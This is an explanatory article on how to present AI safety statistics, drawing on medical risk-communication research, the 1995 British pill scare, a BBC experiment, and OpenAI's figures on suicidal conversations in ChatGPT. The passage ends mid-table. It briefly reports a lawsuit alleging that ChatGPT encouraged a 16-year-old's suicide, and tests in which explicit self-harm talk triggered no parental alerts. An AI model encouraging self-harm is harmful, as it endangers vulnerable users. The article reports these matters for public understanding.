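# Communicating AI safety statistics to the public and policymakers

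## What an AI failure statistic is made of

AI safety statistics measure how often AI systems fail, cause harm or act in ways their makers did not intend. Some come from tests in which researchers put a model through prepared situations and count the bad outcomes. Others come from counting wrong answers, crashes, complaints or reports to the authorities during ordinary use. The laboratories that build the systems publish these figures, as do public bodies and nonprofits that test or monitor AI from outside. Journalists carry the figures to voters and legislators, most of whom have few other ways to judge how safe the technology is.

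Readers can draw false conclusions from a correct figure. Much of the research on how this happens comes from medicine, where patients and doctors have misread accurate numbers for decades.

### The parts

A hypothetical AI assistant does office tasks such as booking travel and filing invoices. In March its users give it 10,000 tasks and it fails at 20. In April the maker releases a better version, use triples to 30,000 tasks, and the assistant fails at 30. A headline could accurately say that the failure rate halved, from 20 to 10 per 10,000 tasks, that it fell by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.1%, or that the number of failures rose by half, from 20 to 30. Someone who read only the first headline would disagree with someone who read only the last about whether the assistant is getting safer.

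A user deciding whether to give an AI system an invoice needs to know the failure rate. The people who correct its mistakes need to know the total number of failures, because 30 botched invoices take more work to fix than 20, no matter how many others the system processed correctly.

To interpret any of the headlines, a reader needs to know what counted as a failure, how many failures there were (the numerator), how many cases could have been failures (the denominator), how much people used the system (its exposure), what period the figure covers, what it is compared with, and who did the counting.

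The definition matters most because everything else depends on it. If the maker counts only failures that cost a user money, April's count might fall from 30 to 6 with no change in the assistant. Schley (2026) asks "Risk of what exactly" in *How understanding risk empowers communities*. His example is the "risk of COVID", which could mean the chance of catching the virus, needing a hospital or dying.

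In the invented example, the denominator and the exposure are both 30,000 tasks, which is natural for failures in everyday use. Often, though, only the numerator reaches the public. Researchers use the term "denominator neglect" for focusing on the number of incidents and forgetting the rate. Plane crashes make the news more readily than car crashes, yet Schley gives 0.7 deaths per billion passenger miles for planes, 7.3 for cars and 213 for motorbikes. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) cites a British health service page whose only measure of benefit was that breast screening saves about 1,300 lives a year. A woman deciding whether to attend cannot work out her own chances from that, though Brown and de Barra allow that the total may suit an official comparing screening programmes. Likewise, a count of AI incidents without an exposure figure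 may help an official make comparisons, but individuals cannot work out their own risk from it.

The time window is easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct. Climént's *How to communicate risks reported in scientific articles in an understandable way* specifies that one extra case of breast cancer for every 50 users of hormone replacement therapy is a figure for five years of daily treatment. A reader who took it for a yearly figure would overestimate the danger about fivefold. The choice of comparator can also change whether a system looks reliable. April's assistant fails half as often as March's, but if human clerks fail at 5 such tasks in 10,000, it still fails twice as often as they do.

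### Five terms

- *Absolute risk* is how often something happens: in April the assistant fails at 10 tasks in 10,000.
- *Relative risk* is how one risk compares with another: April's risk is half of March's, or "50% lower".
- A *percentage point* is the plain difference between two percentages: from 0.2% to 0.1% is a fall of 0.1 points.
- A *natural frequency* is a risk stated as a count out of a stated group: "10 out of 10,000 tasks" instead of "0.1%".
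- A *reference class* is the group of which a percentage is a percentage: if April's 30 failures hit 30 different people out of 1,500 users, the assistant failed 0.1% of tasks and 2% of users.

Relative risk is the most likely to mislead because it leaves out the starting rate. A fall from 20 failures per 10,000 to 10 is "50% lower", but so is a fall from 2,000 to 1,000. Relative risk can also make the same change look large or small, depending on whether it is calculated from failures or successes. When failures fall from 20 to 10, the assistant's successes rise from 9,980 per 10,000 to 9,990, an improvement of about 0.1%.

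Mistakes about the reference class are harder to notice. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% risk of sexual problems. Many patients thought they would have problems in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients would have a problem, and patients who heard it put that way were much less afraid of the drug.

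Natural frequencies help most when the count comes from a test. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer use breast screening as an example. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer, and the mammogram detects about 7 of them. It also gives a false alarm for about 69 of the 992 healthy women. So 76 women test positive, and 7 of them (9%) have cancer. Many physicians who got the same facts as percentages confused the 9% with the test's 90% detection rate; with natural frequencies they did much better.

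The same arithmetic applies to AI. A company with millions of conversations cannot have people read them all, so it may use software to flag the failures. Suppose the software catches 90% of the invented assistant's failures and wrongly flags 1% of the tasks that went well. In 10,000 April tasks, it catches 9 of the 10 real failures and also flags about 100 tasks that went well. If the company published the number of flags as its failure count, it would report about 109 failures when there were 10. The rarer the failure, the larger the share of flags that are false, which is why the base rate (how common the failure is before anyone tests for it) matters.

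### The pill scare of 1995

A British drug warning is the standard example of an accurate number causing harm. On 18 October 1995, on the advice of its Committee on Safety of Medicines, the government wrote to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists about seven brands of contraceptive pill. Three new studies had found that these "third-generation" pills carried twice the risk of venous thrombosis (a blood clot in a vein) that older pills did. Broadcasters began phoning at nine the next morning, and officials brought the public announcement forward to midday, according to the health secretary's statement in Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament.

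The official estimates, which a minister later set out in Hansard (1996), were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and about 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones. That is a relative increase of 100% and an absolute increase of 15 in 100,000, or about 1 in 7,000, the figure used in *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009). Some 1.5 million British women were on the newer pills, so the extra risk came to roughly 225 clots a year. The MP Jeremy Bray, opening a debate on the affair in June 1996 (Hansard), said 75 to 150, but the rates and user numbers he cited give 225.

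Many women stopped taking the pill. An official study, reported for The Independent in *Health* (Laurance, 1997), estimated 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions; Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give 26,000 and 13,600. *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011), which compares outcomes before and after the announcement date, probably gives the most careful causal estimate. In the five months after the warning, conception rates rose by more than 7% and abortion rates by more than 9%, mostly among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. Pregnancy carries about twice the clot risk of the newer pills, so women who stopped and conceived had raised the risk they were trying to avoid, as *The risks of telling all* (Stewart-Brown, 1996) pointed out at the time.

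EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), a review by the European drug regulator, found a real difference and put the newer pills' risk at 1.5 to 2 times that of the older ones. Del Bono and colleagues' claim that later evidence disproved the original number therefore looks too strong.

Gigerenzer argues that there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. Some evidence supports this. Four days after the announcement, the government's Chief Medical Officer defended the warning in a newspaper article, *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995), that mentioned "twice the risk" but gave no rate. But he also called the risks small, and the health secretary told Parliament that the risk was half that of pregnancy and that women should stay on their pills until they had seen a doctor. Stewart-Brown even wrote that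 the committee had announced absolute rates, though the rate she quoted for the newer pills was the official figure for the older ones. The press release also advised women on the seven brands to change, in general, to another, and some of the doctors they turned to had not yet received the letter. The missing "1 in 7,000" was probably one of several causes of the panic, but there is no way to test whether a press release that included it would have prevented the panic.

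The baseline for comparison was also a choice. Ann Furedi, then director of the Birth Control Trust, a charity, argued in The Independent's *Health* that the government could have presented the same research as good news. Doctors had usually quoted a clot risk of 30 in 100,000 for the pill. The newer pills were no worse than that figure, and the older ones carried half that risk.

### Informing and persuading

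Risk communication research studies how people take in and use information about dangers. A typical experiment states one risk in two or more formats, shows each format to a different group and compares the groups. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on a large review of such work in health, lists the kinds of outcome that researchers measure, which are roughly how a number makes people feel (affective), how big the risk seems to them (perceptual), whether they have understood it (cognitive) and what they decide (behavioural).

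Comprehension is the easiest to test, and even experts can do badly. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand the claim that mammography screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25%. Most of that third thought it meant 250 fewer deaths among every 1,000 women, when the best estimate is about 1 fewer. Accuracy of judgment is separate, because a person can repeat "30 in 100,000" correctly and still feel that it is a large number. Decisions are harder still to score, because two people who understand a risk equally well may reasonably choose differently.

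That last difficulty separates informing from persuading. A writer who wants to inform has succeeded once readers understand the risk, even if they don't then do what a persuader would want. The first rule in *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), as listed in *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023), is "Inform, not persuade". Some advice to groups that work on AI risk favours persuasion instead. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that informing people about AI risk is too vague a goal and recommends informing them in order to steer them towards certain careers.

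Persuaders can mislead people with accurate numbers. Brown and de Barra describe "mismatched reporting", in which a benefit appears as a relative risk and a harm as an absolute one. An American advisory panel on screening wrote that one kind of bowel examination cut the risk of death by 59% and perforated the bowel in about 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. Both figures may be right, but a patient cannot use them to weigh the benefit against the harm.

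*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two experiments in which British adults read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included harms and uncertainties. With nuclear power, the persuasive message won significantly more support, but readers trusted it less. With COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages did not differ in how much readers trusted them or in their effect on intentions to get vaccinated. In both experiments, people who began neutral or hostile trusted the balanced message more. Giving up trust to gain support might suit a campaigner with one vote to win, but it is a poor choice for anybody who has to publish figures every year and wants sceptics to believe them.

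### What a striking figure is worth

A laboratory sells the system whose failures it counts, so "failures halved" is advertising. An alarming figure can also benefit the laboratory. A test in which a model does something frightening also shows that the model is powerful, and publishing it makes the company look candid and may help it in arguments over regulation. Watchdogs depend on grants or public budgets and on being heard, and a rising total helps them justify their work. In the invented example, they would have reason to lead with "30, up from 20". They also face more blame for withholding a warning than for overstating one. The health secretary in 1995 asked MPs to imagine the reaction if a Sunday paper had revealed that he was withholding the committee's advice. Journalists need readers, and a doubling makes a better story than 15 in 100,000. Stewart-Brown thought the press "hungry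 for good stories" and wanted a code of conduct for both journalists and health professionals.

The pill's manufacturers also had a stake. By Bray's account in Hansard, one of them flew the researcher behind one of the three studies from Montreal to Heathrow for a press conference criticising the committee, and another paid for a London conference where it argued its case to 400 family planning doctors. *A Tale as Old as Time* recounts a tally from the end of 1998 in which three major studies without industry money had found the higher clot risk and three with industry money had not.

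Researchers have to choose whom to compare and what to adjust for, and honest people can choose differently, so this does not show that anyone cheated. A motive also doesn't make a number wrong. The committee had its own reasons to sound the alarm, but six years later its estimate of a doubling was still within the European regulator's range, at the top.

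## Relative and absolute risk: the BBC news experiment

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* describes an experiment that Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) ran with the BBC in March 2019. They took a real press release about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking skills less severe than dementia, and worked with the BBC on two news stories that differed only in how they presented the risk.

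For about a day, the BBC News website showed each visitor either the relative or the absolute version, with a link to a survey at the end. Readers of the relative version learned that people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week had a 50% lower chance of the condition than people who ate fewer than one. Readers of the absolute version learned that about 9 in 100 people in the first group had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 in the second. The researchers analysed responses from 1,093 of the 1,691 people who started the survey, following a plan they had registered before looking at the data.

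The survey asked some readers to recall the figures they had read and others to convert them into the other format. The main comparison is between readers who recalled the two rates they had read and readers who had to estimate those rates after reading only "50%".

| | Read both rates, recalled them | Read "50%", estimated the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 313 | 189 |
| Median answer for the higher risk (truth: 19 in 100) | 19 | 17 |
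| Median answer for the lower risk (truth: 9 in 100) | 9 | 9 |
| Median error on the higher risk, in points | 0 | 11 |
| Median error on the lower risk, in points | 0 | 6 |
| Mean error on the higher risk, in points | 5.6 | 16.1 |

The people who had to estimate did surprisingly well as a group, with median (middle) answers of 17 and 9. But 97% of them were wrong, and half missed the higher risk by 11 points or more, guessing at most 8 in 100 or at least 30.

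Farmer and colleagues attribute the good medians to a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, in which guesses that are too low cancel guesses that are too high. This doesn't help individual readers, because each decides alone whether to eat more mushrooms. A reader who thinks the risk falls from 4 in 100 to 2 sees a benefit for 2 people in 100, while one who thinks it falls from 60 to 30 sees a benefit for 30. The correct figure was 10. The effect would be useful if readers decided by majority vote. For instance, a vote on whether the higher risk was above 15 in 100 would have come out right. But a minister reading a safety statistic, like a reader of the mushroom story, has only their own estimate to go on.

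Most of the estimators seem to have understood what "50%" meant. Among the 159 who gave mushroom eaters the lower risk, the most common pattern was to put it at half the other one. What they lacked was the starting rate. (The other 30 gave mushroom eaters the *higher* risk, perhaps because they mixed up the two questions.)

Readers' ratings gave no sign that "19 in 100" against "9 in 100" is duller or harder to follow than "50%", as editors might worry. The two stories scored the same for interest, and there was no overall difference in how easy people found them to understand. However, readers of the relative version rated their understanding lower if the survey had first asked them to estimate the absolute risks. Farmer and colleagues think the question made people doubt what they had understood. Ordinary news readers aren't asked this question, so they probably don't notice that a relative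 figure leaves anything out.

The absolute version still left some readers confused. When asked for the relative reduction, readers of this version most often answered 10%, which is the difference in percentage points. The correct answer was 53%. Farmer and colleagues admit that the question was ambiguous, and they had left it out of their registered analysis for that reason.

### How far to trust the comparison

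People who had just read "19 in 100" could recall the number 19, while the other group had to guess it, so the first group was almost certain to do better. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far off people are without the rates than of how well they reason with them. A tougher test would ask both groups a question that neither story had answered, such as whether the benefit was worth a change of diet. Still, the second group's handicap is realistic, because anyone who reads only "50% lower" in a newspaper also has to guess the rates.

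Assignment to the two versions was not fully random either. The website showed the absolute version by default, and only readers whose browser settings allowed it could get the relative one. This is why 647 of the people analysed had read the absolute version and 446 the relative.

Among readers of the relative story, 257 completed the recall task but only 189 completed the estimation task, while among readers of the absolute story, similar numbers completed each. If the survey split people evenly, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some people may have given up when asked for a number they had never seen, in which case the true errors are probably larger than the published ones.

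About 80% of the participants had a degree, their average age was 52, and all of them had chosen to take part after reaching the end of the story. Within this sample, education did not predict how accurate people's answers were, so although the general public might do worse, the direction of the bias is unclear.

Absolute figures did not fix the story's other weaknesses either. The research was a cross-sectional study in Singapore, which compared people at a single point in time and so cannot establish that mushrooms protect anyone. Both versions still told readers that eating mushrooms "lowered the chances" of the condition. The figure of 19 in 100 was the rate among the people in that study, who are the wrong reference class for a 30-year-old BBC reader.

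### Readers without a base rate

The accuracy of the medians depended on readers having a rough idea of how common memory problems are. Farmer and colleagues warn that the effect might disappear with a rare disease, and that errors caused by a widespread misconception about a risk would not average out.

*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports an older experiment consistent with this, a telephone survey of 952 adults in Michigan. Interviewers asked whether a friend should take a drug that would greatly reduce her chances of a crippling bone disease, and two-thirds said yes. Some people then heard that the drug would also double her risk of breast cancer, and others that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The share recommending the drug fell by more than two-thirds among those told the risk would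 double, and by less among those given the rates.

When the drug's benefit was to the heart, describing the fall in risk as "by more than half" or as from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 made no difference to people's recommendations. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that these rates were close to what people already assumed. It may also matter that most people already favoured the drug, so fewer could be swayed by good news. For breast cancer, the stated rate was probably far from what people assumed. An American woman's lifetime risk is about 1 in 8, so people who heard "double" may well have been doubling something much larger than 1 in 10,000. If so, they reasoned sensibly from the base rate they knew, but the scenario used a different one without pointing this out.

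AI failures are probably more like the breast cancer case than the heart disease one, though this is an inference, since both experiments were about health. Many BBC readers will have known somebody with a failing memory. Far fewer people have any idea how often an AI agent deletes the wrong file, and their beliefs may come from news reports of the worst cases. If nearly everyone guesses too high, the median guess will be too high as well.

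The invented assistant in the previous section went from 20 failures in 10,000 tasks to 10. A reader who is told only that "failures halved" has to guess the starting rate. If they guess one task in ten, they will put the new rate at one in twenty, or 500 in 10,000, which is 50 times the true rate. Readers also have to guess a starting rate when they are told that Waymo's driverless cars have a certain "percent fewer crashes" than human drivers, though most adults know at least something about car crashes.

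### Persuasion

Most experiments on the two formats have asked people about choices rather than rates, and the differences can be very large. In a 1993 study by Malenka and colleagues, which Farmer and colleagues summarise, 57% of patients chose a hypothetical medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. Hembroff and colleagues cite a similar result for a drug that lowers blood fats, which 88% of patients were willing to take after reading the relative figure and 42% after reading the absolute one. *What do we know about communicating risk?* reports that patients with high blood pressure would rarely have refused treatment after seeing a relative figure, but 23% would have refused after seeing an absolute one.

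Medical training does not seem to protect people much from this framing effect. Perneger and Agoritsas (2011), again as Farmer and colleagues report, described to doctors and patients a new drug that reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing ones. Among doctors, 94% agreed that the drug was effective when given the relative reduction, compared with 68% when given the same change as 2 percentage points. Among patients, the figures were 90% and 67%.

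It is less obvious which doctors were mistaken. The drug did reduce deaths, so "effective" was arguably the right answer, and the relative figure led more of them to it. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, count the same trial as evidence that relative figures help people pick the better option. Their review is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that collects experiments on how people read health figures. The two uses of the trial are compatible because a relative figure makes it easy to see which treatment is better, but hard to see whether it is better by enough to justify the side effects.

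Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* found the same pattern in pooled results. Akl and colleagues wrote the 2011 review, which drew on 35 studies, for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It measured effects in standard deviations, which express the gap between two groups relative to the ordinary spread between people. Relative figures were 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than absolute ones, so the typical reader of a relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who saw an absolute one. Relative figures also made the benefit seem larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, but understanding was practically the same, with a difference of 0.02.

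That last result counts against the claim that absolute figures are simply clearer, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from 0.39 in favour of absolute figures to 0.43 in favour of relative ones. Akl and colleagues found no study of policymakers and none that measured what people went on to do, and their search ended in 2007.

More recent work has strengthened the finding on persuasion but has not settled the one on understanding. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found 14 results in which relative figures produced stronger intentions to act and 3 in which the difference was not statistically significant. In Part 1, they rated most of the evidence on understanding as weak or insufficient, largely because few studies were similar enough to compare. Relative figures may help people pick the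 largest of several effects, while a pair of before-and-after percentages may help them work out the size of a single effect. They could draw no conclusion about trust.

### Where format makes little difference

Some choices about how to present numbers seem to matter very little. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, a Croatian trial with 245 participants, found that people understood a summary equally well whether it gave results as percentages or frequencies. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that bar charts have no more effect on intentions than numbers alone, and weak evidence that it does not matter whether figures appear in a table or a sentence.

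The Croatian result does not necessarily contradict Cochrane's finding that people understand natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. Cochrane's evidence came from diagnostic and screening tests, in which the reader has to combine several rates, as in the mammogram example. Swapping "15%" for "15 in 100" in a single statement is a much smaller change. Benda and colleagues reserve the term "natural frequency" for problems with several steps, because using it more loosely makes consistent findings look contradictory.

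The "1 in X" format does seem to cause problems for readers. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, an experiment with 534 people, 76.5% of those who read about a rise in immigration as "1 in X" judged it to be high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read it in percentages. Benda and colleagues also found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a shared denominator, such as 5 in 100 and 4 in 100, than from "1 in 20" and "1 in 25", where the larger denominator means a smaller risk.

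### What relative figures are good for

Researchers have a good reason to use relative risks. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, note that relative effects tend to be more consistent than absolute ones across groups of patients. For example, a drug may halve the risk for people at high and low risk alike. The same might hold for AI. If a new version halves failures on both easy and hard tasks, "half" is true for every customer, but "10 in 10,000" is true only for a customer with an average mix of tasks. A developer would have to check whether improvements in AI systems are that even.

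This suggests publishing both relative and absolute figures, and Waters, Sullivan and colleagues (2009), in *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, say that the combination works best when the aim is to educate. The choice of absolute figures also matters. When Malenka and colleagues gave patients the base rate and the relative change, only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit. "It failed at 20 tasks in 10,000, and we have halved that" makes readers calculate the new failure rate, so it is clearer to write "20 in 10,000 before, 10 in 10,000 now".

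Farmer and colleagues do not recommend absolute figures for everything. A seat belt is very unlikely to save somebody on a given journey, but wearing one takes almost no effort and the harm it prevents is severe, so a relative figure may be the better guide to what to do. One could argue the same for a safeguard against a rare and disastrous AI failure, but only if the safeguard takes little money or effort, and readers would need to know that too.

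Journalists who want to report absolute risks cannot always find them. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68% of the trials and cohort studies left absolute risks out of the abstract. About half of those papers did not give them anywhere else.

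## OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations in ChatGPT

An absolute risk can also give readers opposite impressions, depending on whether they see it as a percentage or as a number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and called such conversations "extremely rare". On the same day, Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that this came to more than a million people a week.

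OpenAI's post gave a percentage but no number of people. Reporters calculated the number from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month, as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* explained. 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users and the rate stayed the same, the count would rise to 1.8 million, although the average user would be no more likely to have such a conversation.

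OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure is lower than the one for users, even though it includes implicit signs, because it is a percentage of messages. Someone who sends 100 messages in a week, five of them about suicide, counts as one affected user but adds 95 other messages to the total.

Publishing the rate and the count together makes mistakes easier to catch. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that 0.7% of weekly users, "around 600,000 individuals", showed signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure was 0.07%. A reader who knew that ChatGPT had 800 million users could spot the error, because 0.7% of them would be 5.6 million.

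Adding counts together is riskier because the same person may be counted twice. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* said in its subheading that "millions" of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI put each group at 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, but noted that its categories overlap, so the combined total could be from 1.2 million to 2.4 million.

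### Percentages, counts and "1 in X"

Psychologists have known for decades that people can react differently to equivalent numbers. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The clinicians saw much more danger in a risk of "2 out of 10" than in a risk of "20%", which Slovic and colleagues attributed to frequencies bringing more frightening images to mind. According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, clinicians in the earlier study were also more inclined to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after "20% likely".

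Denominator neglect would make large counts especially alarming. Reyna and Brainerd (2008), in *Numeracy, ratio bias, and denominator neglect*, describe a related tendency, known as ratio bias, to judge an unlikely event more likely at 10 in 100 than at 1 in 10. In the classic experiments, people preferred a lottery with a 10-in-100 chance of winning to one with a 1-in-10 chance. The phrase "more than a million people a week" leaves out the denominator, which participants in these experiments were given.

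Other experiments have found the reverse. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya with a malaria risk of either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000". On a seven-point scale, women given "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8, and those given "5 in 1000" rated it at 3.1. Women who neglected the denominator would have found 5 in 1000 larger. The team got the same result with 1 in 12 against 10 in 120, but found no difference between 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, so the effect seems to come from having 1 as the numerator. Each woman saw only one version, as a newspaper reader would, whereas players in the lottery studies had compared two side by side.

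The "1 in X" effect has held up, though it is smaller than it first looked. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the comparison five times and found no statistically significant difference in three of them. When they pooled their own data with the original experiments (1,131 people), the effect was 0.42 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). People with better numeracy were no less prone to it. Its cause is still unclear, but Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people picture a "1 in X" risk more easily.

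People also feel safer when more people share a threat, even if they know the probability. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, replicated this "group-diffusion effect" for two health threats. The effect suggests that "1.2 million out of 800 million" might feel less worrying than "15 in 10,000", whereas ratio bias suggests it might feel more worrying. Neither line of research tested numbers this large.

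*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) is probably the most useful experiment for deciding how to present OpenAI's figure. The researchers surveyed 2,500 British adults, most of whom rated five risks of death on a slider from "very low risk" (0) to "very high risk" (100). Each person saw all five risks in a single format. For risks between 1% and 20%, people who read "X in 100" gave ratings about 10 points higher than people who read percentages. "X in 1000" added about 13 points and "1 in X" about 30. The format mattered less at 0.1%, the risk closest to OpenAI's 0.15%. The researchers recommend using mainly percentages, with a count out of 10,000 alongside for balance, because people tend to judge a risk as higher when they read it as a count.

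There is no correct answer to how high 0.15% should feel, so these experiments cannot identify a neutral format. But they suggest that a company wanting to reassure people would choose the percentage, and a newspaper wanting attention would choose the count. The percentage may be especially reassuring to less numerate readers. According to slides from the institute Decision Research, less numerate people saw less risk in a percentage than in a frequency, while more numerate people saw about the same risk in both.

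As with the office assistant's failures, the count and the rate serve different readers: people planning crisis services need the count, and a teacher wondering how common such conversations are needs the rate. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether ChatGPT's users are unusually troubled, and may not realise from the percentage alone how many people it covers. A fair sentence would be: "OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 15 in every 10,000 ChatGPT users (0.15%, or 1.2 million of 800 million) have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent." *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, advises stating the group and the time interval, as this sentence does.

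### False alarms and missed cases

These figures are estimates because OpenAI finds the conversations with a detection system that makes mistakes. OpenAI explained in a footnote that detecting a useful share of the unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease.

Suppose that 150 in every 100,000 users are truly affected and that a detector catches 90% of them. The table shows what happens if it also wrongly flags 0.1% or 1% of everyone else. All the numbers are invented except the 800 million.

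| Per 100,000 users | Wrongly flags 0.1% | Wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users flagged | 135 | 135 |
| Unaffected users flagged | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 12% |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.23% | 1.1% |
| Flagged users out of 800 million | 1.9 million | 9.1 million |

As with the software that checked the office assistant, the second detector's false alarms far outnumber the real cases because the event is rare. Publishing its flags as a count of suicidal users would give a figure of 9.1 million people instead of the true 1.2 million.

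The headline figure of "more than a million" is much less certain than it sounds. If OpenAI's 0.15% were a raw count of flags from the first detector, the same calculation in reverse would put the true rate at about 0.06%, or 450,000 people. OpenAI may well have corrected for false alarms, but it published neither of the error rates that an outsider would need to check this. It did warn that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved.

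Missed cases, by contrast, lower the estimate. People often hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them, and OpenAI's user figure counts only explicit signs, so even a perfect detector would leave out anyone who only hints.

Software can also miss explicit statements, as a test of a related system shows. For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Explicit discussion of these topics triggered no parental alerts. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Some of the 450 prompts may not have warranted an alert, so the two alerts do not mean that the system caught 0.4% of emergencies.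 The system that alerts parents may also need stronger evidence to flag a conversation than the one behind the 2025 estimate, since a false alarm to a parent could do harm that a false positive in a statistic would not.

### Cause and comparison

OpenAI estimated only how often suicidal conversations occur. Even a perfect detector would not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent*, a news story about the post, nevertheless presented the finding as one of OpenAI's most direct statements on how AI can "exacerbate mental health issues". The 0.15% figure could arise because ChatGPT worsens some people's distress, because people already in distress turn to it, or both. It could arise even if talking to ChatGPT usually helped, since people might return the following week and be counted again.

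Some evidence suggests that people in distress seek out chatbots. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey of 499 American adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Almost half used chatbots for mental health support, and most gave accessibility and cost as reasons. Some of the distress recorded in ChatGPT conversations therefore probably comes from people who were already distressed when they turned to it, but the survey doesn't rule out that ChatGPT also adds to distress. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare those who used the chatbot with similar people who didn't.

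The weekly rate does not show whether ChatGPT harmed a particular person. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. The evidence for or against this allegation is in his conversations, and a weekly rate ten times higher would not make the allegation more or less credible.

Comparing ChatGPT's users with the general population is also difficult. EMARKETER quotes a report by the charity Mental Health America that 23.4% of American adults experienced a mental illness in the past year. That is more than 150 times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, but the gap does not show that ChatGPT's users are healthier, because most mental illness does not involve suicidal intent and ChatGPT's users are not all American adults. Survey respondents are also all asked about their mental health, whereas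 OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject.

Even if a survey asked specifically about suicidal intent, an annual figure would be hard to compare with OpenAI's weekly one. Suppose the same people used ChatGPT every week for a year, and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal intent each week. The annual rate would be 0.15% if it was the same individuals every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if it was different people each week. An annual survey figure of 4% could therefore be far above the rate among ChatGPT's users or only about half of it. A fair comparison would need a survey that asked people of similar ages and nationalities about the past week. Even then, some people may tell a chatbot things that they would hide from an interviewer.

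### The 65% to 80% reduction

OpenAI's post mainly announced that ChatGPT had improved. OpenAI wrote that a recent update had reduced "responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* turned this into a claim about safety. But OpenAI was counting replies that did "not fully comply" with its own guidelines, and a reply could fall short of those without being dangerous, for example by being kind but omitting a helpline. Moreover, the 80% figure was for emotional reliance on the chatbot, while OpenAI's estimate for suicide and self-harm was 65%. The table lists this estimate with two other comparisons from the same post.

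| Suicide and self-harm replies | Compared with | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | Not stated | 65% fewer undesired |
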